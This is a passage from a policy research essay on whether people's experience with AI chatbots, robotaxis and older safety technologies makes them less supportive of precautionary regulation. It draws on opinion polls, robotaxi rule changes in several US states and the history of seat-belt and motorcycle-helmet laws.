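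Both studies are about bans or slowdowns, while most of the polls above are about regulation in general. The public distinguishes between the two. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 66 percent agreed that governments should now regulate AI with subjective experience, but only 31 percent supported a ban. It would make sense for using AI to affect people's views on bans more than their views on regulation, because a ban can take away something they like and an audit normally doesn't. But the evidence for this is thin, because the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer people used AI, and the systems in question were mostly hypothetical. Trust also differs from felt benefit, since someone may trust a tool they have never found a use for.

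### Opinion over time

Demand for regulation has not fallen since 2023, as it should have if use strongly reduced it and nothing else was pushing it up. Quinnipiac found that the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026, while the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 percent. In Navigator's polling, support for more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported that half of Americans already used AI at least once a week at the start of that period.

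Most of the rise in concern about AI, by contrast, came before most people had used a chatbot, and concern has changed little as use has spread. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, when only 18 percent had used ChatGPT. Use of ChatGPT has more than doubled since then, but the share who were mainly concerned was still 52 percent in June 2026.

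Opinions about whether AI is good for the country have been less steady. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) reports that 35 percent of voters thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America in June 2023. The figure rose to 48 percent in July 2025 and fell back to 39 percent by March 2026. The first two polls alone would have suggested that people were coming to like AI as they got used to it.

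These trends are stronger evidence against a large effect of AI use than against a small one. Pew's measure of chatbot use rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. If each new user became eight points less likely to want more regulation, as the Annenberg gap would suggest, the national share wanting more regulation would have dropped by only about one point. No poll could separate a drop that small from the other changes in public opinion on AI in those years.

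Most people also still think that AI is moving too fast. Pew found in February 2026 that 63 percent thought so and 2 percent thought it was moving too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64 percent of a random panel of 2,140 adults thought so in September, though 8 percent now wanted it to move faster.

### Data centers

Using AI seems to make the least difference to people's views on data centers. In the Annenberg summer survey, 64 percent of non-users opposed new data centers in their area, as did 60 percent of both light and heavy users. Opposition among all adults had risen from 49 to 61 percent in about four months, by far the largest change on any question the center repeated.

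In most other polls, a majority was also opposed. In March, Quinnipiac found 65 percent against and 24 percent in favor of an AI data center in their community. Gallup found seven in ten against that month, including 48 percent strongly opposed, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found 65 percent against in a survey of more than 3,200 adults. Morning Consult found the lowest opposition, at 47 percent, and this fell to 24 percent when the question included a package of local benefits such as lower electricity bills, 500 jobs and money for schools.

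The evidence is mixed on whether opposition to data centers reflects opposition to AI itself. Seb Wride of the polling company Public First argues in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, that the resistance reflects growing concern about AI in general as well as worry about water and energy. The Annenberg results suggest otherwise, because opposition to data centers rose by 12 points without a significant change in the share who expected AI to harm the country or the share who wanted more regulation. Most opponents in Quinnipiac's poll also chose practical reasons from a list, with 72 percent choosing electricity costs and 64 percent water use, but the list didn't include dislike of AI, so it can't settle the question.

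Opposition to data centers also differs by party. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* describes a Politico and Public First poll in which 53 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33 percent of Donald Trump's. The results of local votes in November 2026 were consistent with general opposition to data centers. People who use AI every day seem either not to connect the benefits they get from chatbots with the data centers that run them, or to want those data centers built elsewhere.

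### Outside the United States

Most of these polls are American, and Americans might be unusual. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, using quota samples of at least 2,000 adults per country. On average, respondents in each country agreed that AI "requires regulation", most strongly in China, the UK and the US and least strongly in South Africa and India.

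Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which respondents saw pairs of hypothetical proposals and had to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied independently in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

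Support for regulation was higher among people with more education, more income and more knowledge of AI. In the US, people with more education and income are also more likely to use AI, so this doesn't fit well with the idea that likely users want fewer rules. But respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others. They may want AI regulated but be less willing to give up progress for it, so they might join a campaign against a rule that visibly slowed the technology down.

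A German survey suggests another reason answers might change. The polling institute FORSA telephoned 1,506 people in June 2023 for the federal government and asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, found that the answers depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. If people judge regulation partly by the rules already in place, the majority who want more regulation could shrink as legislatures pass laws, even if nobody wants those laws repealed.

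Neither study measured how often people used AI. Comparisons over time are rarer in other countries, but *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which used two survey waves in Switzerland, found that people accepted AI less after the boom than before it.

### What general support can't tell a forecaster

AI use varies with income, occupation and age. In Quinnipiac's poll, 62 percent of workers in households earning over $200,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 11 percent in households earning under $50,000. White-collar workers were more than twice as likely to do so as blue-collar workers. In the Annenberg panel, adults aged 30 to 49 were about twice as likely as those over 65 to be heavy users. Each of these traits might affect views on regulation, and not necessarily in the same direction. Quinnipiac found more demand for regulation among college graduates than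 among others, so education could be hiding part of an effect of AI use. Annenberg's statistical controls might have helped separate these influences, but they were for the question about AI's effect on the country.

Self-reported use is also an imperfect measure. YouGov's *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI*, which covers several European countries, warns that many people may not know when they are using AI. Pew found that 60 percent of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots, so some people whom pollsters count as non-users probably benefit from AI most days. Counting them as non-users may still be right for this question, because people who don't credit a benefit to AI don't feel that AI is helping them.

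The more serious limit is that asking about "more regulation" alone doesn't tell people what they would have to give up. The Rutgers question gives innovation as the trade-off, but innovation is remote from most people's lives. Nobody in these polls had to choose between a safety rule and a tool they relied on at work. Someone can sincerely want stricter regulation and later be furious when a law removes a service they like. Polls on robotaxis come closer to this choice because they concern a service that people in some cities already use.

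General support for regulation may also fail to protect a particular law because people have little faith in those who would write and enforce it. In Pew's February survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Labow found that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI. A company that wants to get rid of a rule can argue that the rule is clumsy, without taking the unpopular position of opposing regulation in general. Many people who want more regulation will be ready to believe it.

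Few people treat AI as a priority, either. In October 2026, 21 percent of Navigator's respondents put it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. AI's low priority weakens both sides, since users who dislike a rule are no more likely to base their vote on it than the majority who approve.

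Pew's figures suggest that many people use chatbots without much affection for them. Only 36 percent of users enjoyed them a great deal or a fair amount, while 25 percent enjoyed them not too much or not at all. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which followed 114 people for over a year, found that they came to feel more dependent on AI while both their positive and their negative attitudes toward it weakened. The sample is small, and the study is about unhealthy use, not policy. But if the pattern is general, AI companies will find it easier to get people to rely on them than to like them, and platform power, as Culpepper and Thelen describe it, requires both.

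### Following the same people

Tracking the same people over time could show whether using AI changes their views on regulation or whether people who already hold certain views are more likely to take it up. Analysts could start with the Annenberg panel, checking whether people who moved from light to heavy use between spring and summer became more content with the level of regulation than similar people whose use stayed the same. They could also check whether people who were content in spring were more likely to increase their use by summer. The center has published one result of this type, which found that AI use in the spring did not predict opposition to data centers in the summer.

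Two survey waves four months apart are probably not enough to answer the question about regulation. Among the 1,241 people who answered both, the share who wanted more regulation rose by 3.4 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. If 200 people had become heavy users, the margin of error for that group would be about nine points, which is larger than the effect in question. Reducing it to four points would take roughly a thousand new heavy users.

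Some of the people whose reported use changed probably also remembered it differently the second time, since the correlation between the two answers on frequency of use was only 0.66. The share of the panel who reported using AI at least a few times in the past month fell from 67 percent in spring to 59 percent in summer, perhaps because fewer people were studying.

A larger panel that ran for several years would help, especially if it recorded why people started using AI. Rutgers found that 31 percent of employed adults have jobs that require AI. These workers didn't start using it because they liked it, so comparing them with similar workers whose jobs don't require it would remove much of the self-selection. If the workers who had to use AI became less supportive of regulation, using it would be the likely cause.

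Even that would not show what people do when a rule takes a service away. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after a restriction takes effect, along with people in a similar place without one. The school bans in New York and Los Angeles were good opportunities for such a study, with parents in a district that kept its chatbots as the comparison group.

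## Robotaxis and experiments: what first-hand experience changes

Robotaxis carry paying passengers without a driver. Some American cities have had them for years while others have none, so the effect of experience on opinion is easier to study with robotaxis than with chatbots. The dominant operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In November 2026, Waymo ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

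### San Francisco changes its mind

In September 2023, 44 percent of San Francisco voters supported letting driverless cars carry passengers in the city and 51 percent opposed it, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). By July 2025, 67 percent supported it and 29 percent opposed it. The share strongly opposed fell from 35 to 16 percent.

GrowSF is a local political group that favors the technology. Its *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) uses the result to urge the city government to "embrace innovation", and gives readers a tool for emailing the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. But the change is too large to be chance. The July poll reached 802 voters, and even if the earlier one reached only 400, the margin of error on the change would be about six points.

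In a 2026 *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, which Mass Transit republished, 42 percent called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18 percent were negative and 39 percent had mixed feelings. These figures would match GrowSF's if about two-thirds of the people with mixed feelings leaned toward allowing the cars. So most of the city probably accepts robotaxis, though many without much enthusiasm. Among self-described progressives, 30 percent were against the cars and 25 percent were in favor.

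### Did riding cause the change?

GrowSF's explanation is that residents got used to the cars and saw that they worked. But other things changed between the two polls.

Some of the increase in support may reflect Cruise's departure rather than a change of mind about Waymo. In September 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running robotaxis in San Francisco alongside Waymo, and several incidents had already hurt its reputation. On October 2, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged them about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and General Motors later gave up the business. The accident came after GrowSF's first poll, so it can't explain why support was low then. But by 2025, voters were mostly judging Waymo, which had the better record, instead of both companies.

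By 2025, Waymo's supporters could also cite much better safety data. GrowSF cites research covering 56 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transportation chief, has questioned such reports, but voters seem to have found the general claim convincing. When GrowSF asked supporters why they backed Waymo, 30 percent said the cars were safer than human drivers and 16 percent said they were safer than ride-shares. Another 18 percent called the service dependable or efficient, and 9 percent mentioned convenience or availability. People can learn about crash rates without ever taking a ride, and nobody notices a crash that a safer car avoided. Much of this support may therefore not come from a benefit people have felt, although some passengers surely feel safer without a stranger at the wheel.

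A change in national opinion is a less likely explanation. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), 26 percent of US adults were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars in March 2025, and YouGov found 25 percent that September. Sherwood News noted that national opinion had not improved over that summer, even though the market had grown. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought driverless vehicles were the safest option fell from 18 percent in 2018 to 13 percent in October 2025, according to UPI. Enthusiasm rose to 32 percent in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), but most of San Francisco's change came before that.

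Some arithmetic shows how much riding would have to explain. If only riders changed their minds, then:

share of voters who had ridden × rise in support among them = 23 points

Suppose support among riders rose from the city's average of 44 percent to 80 percent. For rides alone to explain the citywide increase in support, 64 percent of voters would have to have taken one by July 2025. Even if every rider became a supporter, the required share would be 41 percent. Riders probably started out more favorable than average, which would make the required share larger. So many people who had never been in a robotaxi probably also came to accept them, perhaps because they saw the cars every day, heard from friends who used them or read about their safety.

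The comparison between cities has the same problem. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) describes a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers in which 52 percent of people living in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 percent elsewhere. But people in Waymo's cities may have liked the technology more before it arrived, and the survey grouped people by where they lived, so the 52 percent covers many residents who don't use robotaxis. In a Los Angeles survey reported by LAist, the reasons for not riding included safety, limited coverage and that people overwhelmingly drive themselves.

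### Riders trust the cars more but still want oversight

Two national surveys from early 2026 compare people who have ridden in a driverless car with people who have not. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, found that 40 percent of riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of non-riders. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults and also counted those who were somewhat comfortable. By that looser measure, 72 percent of riders and 21 percent of non-riders would be comfortable riding alone. Riders were also about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transportation and to support public spending on it.

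Riders are a select group, however. Batur and Pendyala found that 18.1 percent of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.1 percent of people with some college or an associate degree. The figure was 12.8 percent among adults aged 25 to 44 and 1.1 percent among those 65 and older. People who fear driverless cars presumably avoid riding in them, so part of the gap in comfort must have existed before anyone took a ride.

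The more important result for whether rules last is that riders were just as likely as non-riders to want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and to want to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. About 74 percent of all adults agreed with each statement, according to Batur and Pendyala. Similarly, heavy chatbot users are much more optimistic about AI but only slightly less likely to want more regulation.

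The wording limits what one can conclude, because someone who wants the community to have a say might hope it will invite Waymo in. And nobody asked these riders whether they would accept a rule that made their own trips slower or more expensive.

### California: popular cars and stricter rules

California, which has imposed such a rule, has also seen a popular service fail badly. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

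It is hard to tell how much the blackout reduced public support for the cars. The *Chronicle* published its poll the following year, when residents still remembered the blackout, and more than twice as many respondents liked the cars as disliked them. That rules out a collapse in support. But the *Chronicle* and GrowSF asked different questions, so comparing their polls could miss a drop of five or ten points.

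The rules did become stricter. City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing in March 2026, and the company apologized. In April the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations, which it calls the most comprehensive in the nation (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or location. From July, police could issue a notice when a driverless car broke a traffic law, and the company had 72 hours to respond (Covington, 2026). The blackout can't have been the only cause of these regulations, because they partly carry out a law that already existed.

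In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law on how robotaxi companies must handle emergencies, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law allows fines of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requires better support from operators starting in 2028. Riders had little reason to fight the law because it doesn't take the service away from anyone.

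The freeway ban did take away a service that Waymo's riders already had. Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. It suspended them in May 2026 because its cars kept entering construction zones, and resumed them in late July after updating its software. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101. Six days later the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV gave no end date for the ban, which will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

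The ban restricts a service that people already used and that most San Francisco voters supported. Waymo said it was working with the DMV and stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. If platform power were overwhelming, the DMV might have hesitated, or Waymo might have asked its riders to protest, as Uber once did. But the ban is a fairly mild test of what riders will tolerate, because they can still take the same trips on surface streets and construction workers' lives are at stake. It was also only a few weeks old in early December, and riders may become less patient if it lasts for a year.

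California has loosened other limits, apparently because of companies and state agencies rather than riders. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the city's objections. A month later, GrowSF's first poll found that most of the city's voters opposed the cars, so public support came after the main decision and can't have caused it. The DMV greatly enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026)).

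The April regulations also replaced California's ban on heavy driverless trucks with a permit system that requires 500,000 miles of testing at each stage. First-hand benefits can hardly have contributed to this weakening, because ordinary people don't ride in freight trucks. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued the DMV in response, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

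At least one limit has lasted despite strong demand from users. The *Chronicle* reports that state agencies have barred Waymo from carrying unaccompanied minors even though more people want the service. In the survey that Kothari describes, 30 percent of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12 percent of parents elsewhere. Familiarity may therefore be giving some parents a reason to oppose this limit, but they are still a minority.

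### New York, Boston and Minneapolis: drivers against companies

In New York and Massachusetts, the main opponents of robotaxis are people who drive for a living. In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis in the state outside New York City, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望*, 2026). In the city itself, the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions kept Waymo out (Popa, *New York City has defeated Waymo*, 2026).

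Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York state officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Hochul backed both companies' legislative priorities, but they did not get everything they asked for. Most of the money probably had nothing to do with robotaxis, since an Uber-backed group campaigning for an insurance overhaul reported $12.7 million. In September, a new Waymo-backed advocacy group began promoting self-driving cars as a way to make roads safer. It recruited well-known figures such as a former state motor vehicles commissioner (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). Waymo has no local riders to mobilize in New York, so it has to rely on politicians' friends.

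Boston's prospects also depend on the state. Massachusetts officials had planned to legalize robotaxis through an economic development bill. They dropped the provision in the spring of 2026 after meeting labor leaders, including some from a union that represents more than 70,000 app-based drivers, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). In October, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in neighboring Cambridge (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

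Efforts to protect drivers' jobs don't always succeed. The Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance that would have required a person in every autonomous vehicle. Its supporters worried about safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and in October the council failed to override the veto (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026). Waymo was still testing its cars in the city, so opposition from local riders can't explain the veto.

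Places that keep robotaxis out may find it easy to continue. Their residents have no service to lose, and nationally 71 percent of adults told Pew that they would be not too or not at all comfortable in a driverless car. If daily exposure did change opinion in San Francisco, a ban keeps residents from the experience that could turn them against it.

### Experiments on benefits and risks

Experiments can separate the effect of experience from self-selection, because researchers decide at random who receives the information or the technology.

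A useful technology might come to seem safer because of what psychologists call the *affect heuristic*, the habit of judging both the risks and the benefits of something by how one feels about it overall. People who rate a technology as highly beneficial tend to rate its risks as low, even though a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous.

Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and colleagues (2000) tested this explanation in two experiments, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In the first, participants rated the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies, and some had to answer quickly. The researchers reasoned that people in a hurry would rely more on feelings and less on analysis. As they expected, time pressure strengthened participants' tendency to rate things with high benefits as low in risk.

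The second experiment is closer to the question about AI. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a passage about one of them and then rated it again. Each passage described either the benefits or the risks, as either high or low. Participants tended to change their ratings of both, even though they had read about only one. For example, those who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks to be lower.

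This could help a company that wants a precautionary rule repealed. If a chatbot saves someone an hour a day, that person may start to doubt the dangers the rule was meant to prevent, without learning anything about them. The effect also works in reverse, so a video of a robotaxi driving into a construction zone could make the service seem less useful as well as more dangerous. But the participants rated risks and benefits after reading a short passage, which is very different from opposing a law after years of use. The riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey trusted the technology more but wanted just as much oversight, so a change in perceived risk may not change people's views on rules.

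Researchers have also run randomized trials that gave people AI itself. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, paid more than 400 college-educated professionals to complete two writing tasks and gave a random half of them access to ChatGPT for the second. Those with access worked faster, produced better writing and enjoyed the work more. They also became more excited about automation, but despite these benefits they became more concerned about it too, perhaps because seeing how well the tool did their work made it easier to imagine it replacing them.

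*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes a longer trial, which followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether participants typed or spoke to a chatbot and what they talked about, then measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how access changes attitudes. Neither trial reported any effect on support for regulation.

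Researchers could measure that directly with a robotaxi trial. When Waymo opens in a new city, they could give free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and ask everyone, before and after, about specific rules such as a freeway ban. They would need roughly 550 people in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of eight points, which is about the gap in support for regulation between non-users and heavy users of AI. Denver would have been suitable in the summer of 2026, when Waymo was preparing to launch there. But in Axios' *Poll* (2026), 58 percent of Denver voters who had never ridden in a robotaxi said they were unlikely to, and only 32 percent said they were likely to, so many of the people whose views might change most would turn down the free ride.

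## Seat-belt and motorcycle-helmet laws

American rules on seat belts and motorcycle helmets made it slightly more annoying to use vehicles people already had. They therefore test something different from a ban on robotaxis, which withholds a benefit. People feel the annoyance of a belt or helmet on every trip, but the benefit is much harder to notice because nearly all trips end without a crash. If the inconvenience people feel decides which precautions last, these rules should have been dropped quickly, and some were.

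AI rules can also impose a burden, as a law would if it made people read a warning before every conversation with a chatbot. New York's school ban instead withholds a benefit.

The comparison is imperfect because officials already knew a lot about car crashes, whereas precautionary AI rules rest on much weaker evidence. Seat belts cut front-seat occupants' risk of dying in a crash by about 45 percent, according to *Buckling Up* (2004), a study that Congress requested from the Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies, and few defenders of an AI rule can cite a comparable figure.

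### The car that would not start

Federal standards have required belts in new American cars since the late 1960s, but in the early 1970s only 12 to 15 percent of people wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, wanted carmakers to install airbags or belts that fastened themselves. Neither was ready, so from August 15, 1973, NHTSA required a *starter interlock* as a stopgap on all 1974 models without automatic protection.

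Once a sensor detected someone in a front seat, the interlock let the engine start only if that person then fastened the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. The order mattered because drivers had defeated an earlier buzzer system by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind them. With the interlock, they had to fasten or pull out the belt even to let the engine idle in the driveway.

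The interlock raised belt use. In a study of drivers at 138 sites, described by the Transportation Research Board, 59 percent of those in 1974 cars with interlocks wore a belt, compared with 28 percent of those in 1973 cars with buzzers. An NHTSA survey of 19 cities found 67 percent and 28 percent. Buyers of 1974 cars were probably not much more careful than buyers of earlier models, since belt use differed little between 1972 and 1973 cars with buzzers (25 and 28 percent). The gain shrank over time as motorists disconnected the system or found ways around it.

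Before the requirement, NHTSA had paid for one trial in rental cars, and the results gave some warning of trouble. Drivers wore belts on 56 percent of trips with an interlock and on 49 to 51 percent with a reminder alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

The public reacted much worse than that. Many people found the belts clumsy and uncomfortable, and the seat sensors were unreliable. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, quoted in Roos (2020), *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire as a Violation of Personal Freedom*, says Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about President Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre", the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, and TIME's *SAFETY* attributed the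 vote to the volume and vehemence of this mail. The requirement ended on October 27, 1974, a little over 14 months after it took effect. In his statement on the new law (Ford Library, 1974), President Ford called the interlock "intensely unpopular with the American motorist".

The interlock rule fits the felt-cost account better than any other case. Drivers noticed the rule every day, knew whom to blame and wrote to the people who could repeal it. No company had to mobilize them. But the rule forced most of them to do something they had never done before, with equipment that often didn't work. A reliable interlock might have met far less opposition in a country where most people already wore belts.

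### Barring the regulator from trying again

Congress removed the interlock requirement and also prohibited NHTSA from reinstating it or requiring any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. NHTSA settled on a warning of four to eight seconds, which was nearly useless. In a test at the Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of rental-car drivers with the eight-second system wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers with no reminder.

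The prohibition outlasted the conditions that produced it. By 2002, three-quarters of Americans wore seat belts, and people who always buckle up never notice an interlock. The Transportation Research Board's committee nevertheless advised Congress in 2004 to lift only the limit on reminders. It saw no compelling need to let NHTSA require interlocks, partly because fewer than half of the people interviewed for the study found one acceptable.

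Congress took eight more years to act. According to a note in the U.S. Code, a 2012 amendment ended the eight-second limit and let carmakers use interlocks to comply with a safety standard. The current section, *Nonuse of safety belts*, still prohibits a standard from requiring interlocks. A 14-month rule has therefore led to a prohibition that has lasted more than 50 years, though Congress narrowed it in 2012.

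A related dispute concerns drunk driving. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directed NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. Opponents in Congress call it a "kill switch". Sober drivers would have no reason to notice the system if it worked perfectly, but if it sometimes kept them from starting their cars, it would revive the complaints of 1974.

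### Voters repeal belt laws, and legislatures restore them

After the interlock's failure, NHTSA went back to promoting automatic protection. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred it by two to one over policies that forced people to wear belts. In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but offered to drop the order if states covering two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. Belts were already in every car and airbags were expensive, so the carmakers lobbied hard for the state laws.

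By late 1986, 26 states had passed seat-belt laws, according to TIME, and voters in two of them had just repealed theirs. Massachusetts voted for repeal by 892,580 to 769,806, according to Massachusetts Election Statistics' *1986*. Nebraska did so by 268,127 to 266,944, according to Ballotpedia's *Nebraska Referendum 401, Mandatory Seat Belts Referendum (1986)*. Both legislatures had passed their laws in 1985.

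The Massachusetts law was mild. The fine was $15, and police could impose it only on people they had stopped for another offense. The radio host Jerry Williams, who led the campaign against the law, said that he and his allies wore belts but "don't want to be forced to do so", according to Mental Floss' *When a Radio Host Led an Uprising Against Massachusetts's Seat Belt Law*. These opponents objected to the compulsion itself, which a forecaster who looked only at inconvenience would have missed.

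Polls didn't predict the result either. Hingson, Levenson and colleagues (1988), in *Repeal of the Massachusetts seat belt law*, had surveyed 1,046 adults that summer and found that 61 percent would vote to keep the law. When the researchers contacted most of them again after the election, 15 percent of the supporters had switched sides, compared with 4 percent of the opponents. If everyone who wasn't a supporter in the summer was an opponent, the switching would have reduced support to 53 percent:

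0.61 × 85 + 0.39 × 4 = 53.4

The law actually received 46 percent, so the people the campaign won over explain only about half of the drop. Much of the rest may come from people who had refused to take part in the summer survey, since Hingson and colleagues found that they were more likely to oppose the law. Majorities of about this size want more regulation in the AI polls, but a 20-point survey lead can disappear when people vote on a particular rule.

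Both states later brought their laws back. Nebraska's legislature debated a new belt law in 1992, when only nine states had none. A speaker in the Nebraska Legislature (1992) said one change since 1985 was that the federal government would soon divert up to 3 percent of highway construction money from states without a belt law. Another speaker said that safety "did not sell" in 1985 and 1986 but did in 1992, and pointed to car advertisements that now featured airbags. Senator Rasmussen argued that the repeal had passed by only about 1,000 votes and that an unpopular school consolidation measure on the same ballot had encouraged people to vote no on everything. The current law took effect on January 1, 1993, according to Nebraska DOT's *Nebraska vs. United States Observed Seat Belt Usage Rates* (2025).

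Massachusetts is better evidence that opinion had changed, because its voters decided the question again. The legislature passed a new law in January 1994, with a higher fine of $25, and opponents forced another referendum. This time voters kept the law by 1,240,271 votes to 844,755, according to Massachusetts Election Statistics. Support had risen from 46 to 59 percent in eight years. The new law also promised drivers a cut of at least 5 percent in premiums for bodily injury insurance if at least half of the people in cars wore belts after a year.

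Other belt laws survived more narrowly in 1994. North Dakota voters upheld theirs with 51.9 percent of the vote in June (Ballotpedia's *North Dakota Referendum 2, Safety Belts Requirement Measure (June 1994)*). In November, they voted 127,553 to 106,203 against repealing it (the North Dakota Legislature's *Safety Belt Law Repeal*). The same day, South Dakota voters upheld their state's law with 51.2 percent (Ballotpedia's *South Dakota Referred Law 2, Require Use of Seat Belts Referendum (1994)*).

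### Helmet laws without the federal penalty

No state required motorcycle helmets before 1966. That year Congress passed a highway safety act, which the federal government used to tell states to make all riders wear helmets or lose some of their highway construction money. Nearly all complied. In 1975 the Transportation Department prepared to penalize the last three holdouts, California, Illinois and Utah, and riders' groups fought the penalty in Washington. Congress ended it in 1976. Cycle World's *up front*, a column from April of that year, credited the victory to the AMA, the national motorcyclists' association, and to individual riders.

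States then began dropping their universal laws, which cover riders of every age. The table's counts come from *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) and *Motorcycle helmet use laws* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The table excludes the District of Columbia, which also has a universal law.

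| Date | States with a universal helmet law | Federal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 47 | Penalty in force |
| 1980 | 19 | None since 1976 |
| End of 1992 | 25 | New grants and a new penalty, passed in 1991 |
| May 1999 | 22 | Penalty repealed in 1995 |
| August 2026 | 17 | No new penalty |

Most of these changes count as weakening under the definitions used here, although nearly everyone calls them repeals. States usually kept the helmet requirement for riders under 18 or 21 and dropped it for older riders. Only three states have no helmet law today.

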